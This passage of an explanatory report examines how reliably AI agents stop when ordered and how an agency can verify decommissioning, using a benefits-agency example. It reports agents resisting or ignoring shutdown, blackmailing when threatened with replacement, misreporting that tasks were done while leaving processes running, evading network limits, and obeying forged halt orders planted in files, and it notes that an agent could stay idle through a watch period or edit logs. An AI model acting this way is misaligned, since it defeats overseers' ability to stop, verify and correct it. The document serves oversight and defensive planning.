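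The budget warning also included an instruction to cease all activity and terminate immediately, but Fable 5 failed to stop 70 percent of the time. When a signature check was available, none of Fable 5's replies to the same warning were non-compliant, though a few of its replies to the various requests contained no decision.

Each figure for Fable 5 comes from 50 replies, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek did not stop when given the plain order in 18 percent of one set of 50 SWE-bench runs and 8 percent of another. The second set covered 19 models, and 15 of them failed to stop at most 10 percent of the time. Sonnet 5 failed 44 percent of the time, and a small Qwen model failed 78 percent of the time.

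### Misconduct in ordinary work

An agent can also misbehave because a shutdown is coming, before anyone orders it to stop. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents for harmful actions in everyday situations where nobody asks for anything harmful. Its benchmark, IMPRESS, gives the agent a job, a log of recent messages and some tools. Each scenario includes a fact that might tempt the agent to misbehave and at least one harmless way to respond. A language model judged the results, and human reviewers of 60 runs agreed with it 95 percent of the time on whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

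On average, the agents took the harmful action in 20.9 percent of scenarios. Chen and colleagues grouped the scenarios by the motive an agent might have for taking that action. The rate was highest, at 26.0 percent, when the motive was saving effort. It was among the lowest, at 15.8 percent, when the motive was resisting shutdown or restrictions, perhaps because developers have given this motive particular attention in safety training.

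The 15.8 percent measures harmful actions rather than refused shutdowns. Suppose the benefits agent reads that the agency will replace it next month unless it clears the backlog, and it sends claimants' files to an outside service to clear it faster. IMPRESS could count this as a harmful action under the shutdown motive, even if the agent would stop at once when told to. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the rates from ShutdownMod.

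IMPRESS also shows why asking a model about its conduct is a poor test of how it will act. When Chen and colleagues described the harmful actions to GPT-4.1 and asked whether they were ethical, it approved of 3 percent. It picked the harmful action 13.5 percent of the time when it had to choose between harmful and harmless ones, and took the harmful action 20 percent of the time when it acted as the agent. Similarly, a model may keep working after a shutdown order even if it had answered that it would accept shutdown.

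Perez argues that in realistic settings an agent usually fails gradually, taking one sensible-looking step after another until it breaks a rule. He cites a monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori that flagged 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. That would give an operator time to intervene, provided the stop command works.

### Why staged dilemmas give higher rates

Some researchers build situations in which an agent has a strong reason to resist shutdown. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. He also reports that in a simulation by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, leading models threatened with decommissioning used blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs.

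In IMPRESS, which used ordinary scenarios, blackmail occurred in 0.3 percent of the cases designed to test for it. The models and methods also differed, but the scenarios probably explain much of such a large gap. Researchers who build dilemmas look for circumstances that will produce the behaviour, and often set the agent's goal directly against the shutdown. A scenario may also leave the agent no harmless way to finish its task, so Chen and colleagues made sure that theirs provided one.

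Time pressure can also make agents misbehave more often. *AM-Bench* (2026) presents its threats without urgency, so researchers can attribute misbehavior to the threat rather than to time pressure. Its 35 scenarios combine five kinds of threat with seven industries.

High rates in staged dilemmas show that a model is capable of the behaviour, but not how often it will happen in use. Suppose an agent resists 90 percent of shutdowns that resemble a dilemma and 1 percent of the rest. If one shutdown in a thousand resembles a dilemma, the overall rate is

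0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 1% ≈ 1.1%

The dilemmas add only about a tenth of a percentage point, though they may include the most dangerous cases. Nobody knows the real proportion because, as Perez points out, there are no real-world base rates for these behaviours.

Tests of ordinary tasks have gaps as well. ShutdownMod covers only software work, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as fully compliant. They tested only goals given in the agent's instructions, so an agent that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. Because they replayed recordings, a reply of "stop" shows what the model would answer, but not that a running program would have ended.

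### Competing explanations

A model that keeps running after a shutdown request may be trying to stay in operation, as the instrumental argument predicts. It may also be trying to finish its task, have misunderstood the request, doubt that the request is genuine, or be responding to signs that it is being tested.

Models resisted some of the six requests more than others. This suggests that self-preservation is not the main cause, because every request ends the run and should then meet about equal resistance. In the signed tests, cancelling the task produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. This fits an agent that is trying to finish its work, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But without signatures, the overseer's emergency halt produced less non-compliance than cancelling the task, although it did not cancel anything. The requests differ in several ways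 at once, so these results can't establish why models resist. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell the agent that another program will complete its task. An agent that cared only about the work would then have less reason to resist, while one that was trying to stay in operation would have as much reason as before.

Misunderstanding explains some of the failures. Kimi read a budget warning as a deadline rather than an order to stop, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18 percent of plain stop orders, far more than any other model. But in nearly half of all the non-compliant replies to that order where the researchers had a reason for the non-compliance, the model accepted the shutdown but chose "postpone" instead of "stop".

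Doubt about the sender matters most on Terminal-Bench, where 39 percent of non-compliant replies called the request suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen. Qwen failed to comply in 2 percent of cases after the signature had been confirmed and in 29 percent of cases without a confirmed signature. But it chose when to ask for a check, so the check may not have caused the difference. Doubt can't explain most of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, where 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after the signature had been confirmed.

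It is harder to tell whether the models recognised that they were in a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat transcripts, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The tested models stopped least often on Terminal-Bench, the opposite of what would be expected if recognising a test made them behave better. However, the tasks and reply formats also differed, and the estimates do not show what the tested models themselves recognised.

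Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 either that its situation was real or that it was simulated. Across 400 scenarios, the model took the harmful action in 21.25 percent when told the situation was real and 18.75 percent when told it was simulated, a difference of ten scenarios. Changing a setting that controls the randomness of the model's output moved the rate by up to 1.5 points, so the 2.5-point difference is weak evidence that the description mattered.

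The models' own explanations are limited evidence too, because another model sorted them into categories and more than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason. Unfinished work and misunderstanding seem to account for more of the failures in these tests than self-preservation does. This can help a developer fix the problem, but an administrator with a deadline has to stop the agent whatever the reason.

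### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that stops when anyone tells it to is also a problem. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on isolated machines but had email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands.

Perez describes an agent that handed control to a stranger. Shortly before, it had refused the same man as an impostor because he had changed his display name but his user number was the same. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of that conversation. Nothing required it to check his user number every time, so it relied on his name and tone and accepted his request to shut down.

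Biyani and colleagues measured a related weakness by planting the overseer's emergency halt request in files and query results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents should have kept working. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, Grok for 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol for 12. Kimi and DeepSeek each stopped for five, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a way to check an order's source trade one failure for the other. This is true of Gemini and Qwen but overstated for some of the other models. When the same emergency halt arrived as an ordinary message, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped every time and Fable 5 stopped 96 percent of the time. These models apparently gave less weight to an order in a file than to one in a message.

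An attacker can get round that defence by sending the order through the usual channel for genuine orders, as the stranger did. If a forged message matches a genuine one in its words, sender name and channel, the agent can't tell them apart, and training it to be more obedient will make the forgery more effective. A genuine order therefore has to contain something that a forger can't copy.

A digital signature can show that a shutdown request is genuine. In ShutdownMod, the signature covered the text of the request, the task and the time of issue. The task and time let the recipient reject a genuine order copied from another task or an earlier date. But the signature protects poorly if the model can skip checking it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped 99.7 percent of the time but confirmed the signature in only 7 percent of cases. Since all the signatures were genuine, the tests also don't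 show whether the models would have rejected a forged one.

At the benefits agency, a claimant could type "Human overseer has requested an emergency halt" into the claim form. If the agent obeyed, everyone behind that claimant would wait longer for their money. The agency should have its program check the signature on every stop order before acting on it, and treat text in a claim as part of the claim rather than as an order. It should also alert a caseworker whenever the agent stops without a signed order. Administrators still need a way to shut down the servers directly, because someone may lose the signing key during an emergency.

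### What an operator may assume

An operator can assume that the better current models will usually stop when they receive a clear, genuine order in the kind of work they have been tested on, but not that every copy will. Suppose each of the benefits agent's twelve replicas has a 96.7 percent chance of stopping, the average on SWE-chat. If they fail independently, the chance that all twelve stop is 0.967¹², or about 67 percent. Because the replicas are identical, they may instead fail together, which would make failures rarer but could leave all twelve running.

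Stronger instructions do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, its rate of harmful actions fell only from 20 to 17 percent. The instruction prevented harm in some scenarios, but GPT-4.1 misbehaved in others where it had previously behaved well.

An agent's statement that it has stopped is also not enough to show that it has. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to switch itself off. Other agents started background processes with no end point, then reported that the task was complete.

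Asking the agent to stop can still be useful. The administrator could send a signed request and give the agent five minutes to save unfinished claims and list its helpers. After that, whatever the agent has replied, she should shut it down herself through controls that its account cannot change.

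## Proving that the system has stopped

After the administrator has shut down the benefits agent, the director has to sign a statement that the agency carried out the order. She did none of the technical work, but her name will be on the statement if a copy of the agent turns up a month later. She therefore needs a procedure that produces records, and she needs to know what each record can fail to show.

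### The Australian procedure

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is a reasonable starting point. Statements 40 to 42 contain seven criteria for retiring an AI system, and the last column of the table applies them to the benefits agent.

| Criterion | What the agency must do | What the director should have before she signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
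| 142, scope | List the parts to shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and give the reason | A list that includes the nightly job, the letter reader, both helpers and the contractor's test installation |
| 143, impact | Find out what depends on the system and what could replace it | The number of claims caseworkers can decide by hand, and the names of other users, such as the tax office |
| 144, notice | Tell staff, partners and users when and why the system will close | The date on which each supplier received the notice |
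| 145, records | Keep compliance records, including those from the retirement | Logs in a store that the agent's account cannot reach |
| 146, disabling | Disable the computing resources dedicated to the system | Dated output from all three regions showing no replicas |
| 147, wiping | Wipe or repurpose equipment and end cloud services | An entry for each disk and cloud account, signed by whoever did the work |
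| 148, report | Record the process, the decisions and the lessons | A final report that also lists what nobody could confirm |

The criteria are written for a planned retirement, with time to study the impact before shutting anything down. If an order arrives with a 17:00 deadline, the administrator has to disable the agent first, and the director can finish the impact analysis the next morning.

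The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* (June 2026) warns in its introduction that retiring agents late can leave "lingering access" and "unintended agent activity". But the shutdown criteria do not require anyone to look for suppliers' copies, watch for activity afterwards or test whether services refuse the agent's credentials. The benefits agency could wipe every machine on its list while the contractor's forgotten key still gave access to the income register.

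The addendum also tells agencies to remove or repurpose each agent's logs, which could conflict with the duty to keep records. The administrator should copy the logs to the records store before removing anything.

An agent's memory needs the same care. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies be able to audit and purge it, and notes that long-term memory lasts across sessions. If the benefits agent has stored a note that hyphenated surnames often fail identity checks, a replacement that inherits the note may repeat the wrongful refusals. Investigators need a copy of the note, but the replacement should start without it.

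### American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the retirement of AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and under revision. NIST's *Govern* warns against indiscriminate deletion, because regulators or investigators may need a system after it has stopped. It suggests that organisations decide where to store retired models and for how long.

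NIST also suggests preserving anything needed to understand or run the retired system, including usernames and passwords. For an agent, this is dangerous unless the administrator has first revoked those credentials, since anyone who finds a saved password that still works can use it to get in. Investigators who need to run the agent can give it new credentials for a copy of the register filled with invented claimants.

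Unlike the Australian statements, NIST's *Manage* covers temporary deactivation as well as permanent retirement. It recommends deciding in advance what level of risk will trigger a stop, finding the root cause afterwards, and setting criteria for putting the system back into use. It does not explain how to check that an agent has stopped.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more specific advice for agents in the form of ten voluntary practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but operators can use them too. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include revoking credentials the agent has accessed, closing hidden routes it could use to return, and checking whether similar agents were involved.

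MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what logs and forensic evidence organisations need for AI incidents. For now, the director has to judge for herself how much evidence is enough.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused logins | A service rejects a particular credential | Credentials that nobody has listed |
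| Network traffic | No machine on the agency's network is contacting the model's supplier | The contractor's laptop, or a copy of the model on a local server |
| Cloud bills | The agency is no longer paying for the agent's servers | Copies in someone else's account, and use too small to attract a charge |
| Job schedulers | No listed job will start the agent | Jobs in other schedulers, and work that starts when a message arrives |
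| Suppliers' confirmations | What the supplier believes it holds | Backups, subcontractors and copies on staff laptops |
| Outside inspection | Faults that the agency's staff overlooked or preferred not to find | Anything that nobody shows the inspector |

A rejected login can show that part of the system is still running. If the income register rejects the agent's account at two every morning, the revocation has worked, but a program is still starting at that time. The best result is that the register rejects the administrator's own test login and then records no further attempts.

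Cloud bills should fall sharply, but they may not reach zero because the agency still pays to store the evidence. The director should ask for an explanation of every remaining charge. A letter from the contractor saying that "the service has ended" may mean only that the contractor has stopped sending invoices, so it is better to ask whether the contractor or any of its suppliers holds a copy of the program, a working credential or a backup, and when each copy last ran.

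Several reports may also leave out the same thing. If the dashboard and the administrator's daily report both use the orchestrator's count, they will omit the replica that an engineer relabelled. The register's access records are more useful because another organisation keeps them for its own purposes.

Logs are weak evidence if the agent could have edited them. In October NIST published design principles for agents' identities, which include recording an agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter and that reveals any tampering. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say that they had found no evidence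 of it. If an organisation has found no evidence of tampering but cannot prove that there was none, the director should write only that no evidence was found.

### How long to wait

A copy that is running but idle may leave no trace for days. Suppose a surviving agent would leave a trace in the logs every seven days on average, at random times. The probability that it leaves none in *t* days is

P(no trace) = e^(−*t*/7)

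If agents act at random times, once a week on average, about 5 percent of them (e⁻³) will do nothing for 21 days, and a three-week watch would miss them. Agents that act less often require much longer watches.

| Average gap between traces | Chance of missing the agent in 21 days | Wait for a 5 percent chance | Wait for a 1 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | Almost none | 3 days | 5 days |
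| 7 days | 5 percent | 21 days | 32 days |
| 14 days | 22 percent | 42 days | 64 days |
| 30 days | 50 percent | 90 days | 138 days |

These figures assume that someone notices every trace. If the monitoring catches only half of them, an agent that leaves a trace every seven days looks like one that leaves a trace every 14, and the chance of missing it in 21 days rises to 22 percent.

The 5 percent is the chance that a surviving agent would stay quiet, which is different from the chance that an agent has survived. The second figure also depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose the director thought before the wait that there was a 20 percent chance of a surviving copy. After 21 quiet days, the chance is

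(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

If a poor inventory had led her to put the chance at 90 percent, the chance would still be about 31 percent after the same three weeks. A good inventory can therefore save months of waiting.

The formula does not apply to scheduled work. If a job runs on the first of each month and the agency shuts the agent down on the second, 21 days without activity end on the 23rd, before the job is next due. The director has to wait at least one full cycle, which is three months for a quarterly job, and then wait for the logs to arrive.

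If staff find another surviving copy or credential during the wait, they have to restart it. At the benefits agency, the wait starts on Thursday at 10:23, when the contractor's key stopped working, rather than on Monday evening. The administrator can also test for some survivors without waiting, for example by putting a marked test letter in the scanning queue and seeing whether anything opens it. This works only for triggers she knows about. An agent that knew about the wait could stay inactive until it ended, so a long period of inactivity is weaker evidence that an agent has stopped if it can read staff email.

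### The stand-down drill

An operator can find many of these gaps before a real shutdown order by running a stand-down drill, in which it tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends the drill, particularly for defence and critical infrastructure, and argues that it has to cover agents working as a team.

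The article's main evidence is the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Investigators found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this coordination.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued supplier notice and a queued account update. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Without relying on the agent's own dashboard, staff then check whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials failed, the subtasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

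The benefits agency could run the same kind of drill with invented claimants. It would give the claims agent, the translation helper and the bank-details helper a batch of test claims, with one payment waiting at a test account. Halfway through, the administrator would revoke only the claims agent's authority. If the translation helper kept passing the claims agent's requests to the register, the drill would reveal a fault that testing each one separately would miss.

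The proposals suggest several requirements that a buyer could put in a contract:

- The agents get no access to live systems until they have passed a drill, as Homeland Security News Wire recommends.
- The supplier shows, under stress, that the buyer can withdraw authority from every process to which an agent has delegated work.
- Records that the supplier does not control confirm the result.
- The buyer's staff keep essential work going without the AI during the drill.
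- An outside evaluator checks that access really ends, and the agents get wider permissions only after a successful test, as Tsipursky suggests.

The second, third and fourth come from Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence programmes. It also proposes that people be able to intervene within the time the mission requires. A drill therefore has to be timed against a limit, which for the benefits agent could be the time before the bank releases the next payment batch.

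Two recent incidents give an idea of how quickly a system can be stopped. Eurasia Review reports that agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI took longer on 20 September, when an agent got around its network restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

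A successful drill is good evidence about the connections it included, on the day it took place. It does not reveal a key that nobody listed, and an agent that recognises the drill may behave better than usual. A new model, helper or supplier is a reason to repeat the drill.

### Deleting a model

Some orders require a company to destroy a model as well as stop using it. The Federal Trade Commission required this of Everalbum in 2021 and has used the remedy since. Under a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023 the commission required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for face recognition and any algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

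The Rite Aid order formally covers suppliers' copies, but the commission still depends largely on the companies' word, because nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A deletion log shows that someone removed one file from one place, but not whether anyone had copied it earlier. Investigators can search for a file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but changing a single number in the weights, or compressing or encrypting the file, gives it a new fingerprint.

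A sworn statement also helps because it makes a named person liable for a false answer, which gives that person a reason to check properly before signing. Encryption can help too, if every copy of the weights has always been encrypted with the same key. Destroying all copies of the key then makes all the encrypted files useless, including the ones that nobody can find. This does not affect a copy that someone saved without encryption. The operator also has to show that no copy of the key survives, which is the same problem as showing that no copy of the weights survives, but with a much smaller file.

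Deletion can also destroy evidence. A tenant who appeals against a refusal may need the exact version of the agent that refused her, and so may the regulator. The October practices call for preserving weights, logs and the actions the controls rejected, to the extent an investigation needs them. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. The agency's logs contain medical letters and bank details, so keeping everything forever is neither lawful nor sensible.

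The best compromise is to delete in stages. The agency removes the agent from its live servers and gives one encrypted copy of the program, its memory and its logs to a custodian, such as a court or an auditor. The order names who may open the copy and for what purpose. When the investigation and the tenants' appeals have ended, the custodian destroys the copy and signs a record of the destruction. If the regulator thinks the model is too dangerous to store, it can shorten the storage period, but it should let investigators finish their tests first.

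Some developers intend to keep their models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It is doubtful that preservation would change that. An agent that resists because its work is unfinished gains little from a promise to store its weights, since storing them does not finish the work. Preservation more clearly helps by letting researchers study old models and developers reverse a mistaken retirement.

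Each stored copy could be stolen, and the developer could run it again. If the benefits agent used a hosted model, the director can state that the agency has stopped using the model, but not that the model no longer exists. A deletion order to the developer would override a voluntary commitment to keep copies, but the authority would have to say so plainly.

### What the director can sign

The order to the benefits agency requires a signed list by Wednesday, long before any waiting period is over. The director should therefore sign twice. On Wednesday she reports what staff have switched off and tested so far, and the final statement follows after the wait. It might read like this:

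> The agency received the order on Monday at 17:00. By Thursday at 10:23 it had stopped every copy and revoked every credential listed in the annex. For the next 32 days, the income register, the bank and the cloud company recorded no activity by the agent. The agency deleted the nightly and monthly jobs, and neither ran when next due. One item is indeterminate because the contractor has not confirmed whether its backup company still holds a copy of the program. An auditor holds one encrypted copy as evidence. I did not do the technical work. The annex names the people who did, and each has signed for it.

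The statement gives dates and places that others can check. It also records the gap at the backup company, which the authority can now pursue with an order of its own. A director who wrote only that "the system has been fully decommissioned" would be claiming more than she knew.

### Conditions for a restart

If the order was a suspension, somebody eventually has to decide whether the agent may run again. The October practices recommend rebuilding the system from verified versions of the weights, program and settings. Before restarting, the organisation should test its monitoring, permissions and shutdown mechanism, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record the decision and the risk that remains. For the benefits agent, the conditions could look like this:

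| Condition | Evidence | Who confirms it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fault is gone | Correct decisions on the old refusals and on new test claims from tenants with hyphenated surnames | The authority, using claims the contractor has not seen |
| The stop works | A stand-down drill on the corrected version | An outside inspector |
| The monitoring works | A planted wrong refusal sets off an alert | The same inspector |
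| The files are the approved ones | Matching fingerprints for the weights, program and settings | An engineer who did not install them |
| Someone accepts the remaining risk | A written decision that says what could still go wrong | The director, then the authority |

Without new test claims, the contractor could correct the known cases and leave the fault in place. Retraining could also reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misconduct harder to detect, and the October practices warn against both. For example, an agent that learned only to avoid the word "surname" in its logs would pass a careless test.

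So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves when to restart their systems. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it could validate that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (testing by people who try to break the system). It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides when they are met, and it loses money during the pause. The public was given no condition for Fable 5's return. California's call for independent verification covers shutdown mechanisms, but a restart depends on more than those.

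It is tolerable for a company to confirm its own restart when it has paused by choice, since a stricter rule might discourage it from pausing at all. After an official order, the authority or an inspector it appoints should confirm the restart, and should do so within a fixed time so that a slow inspection does not turn a suspension into a ban. The agent can then restart with one replica and no nightly job, and with a caseworker reading every refusal before it is sent.
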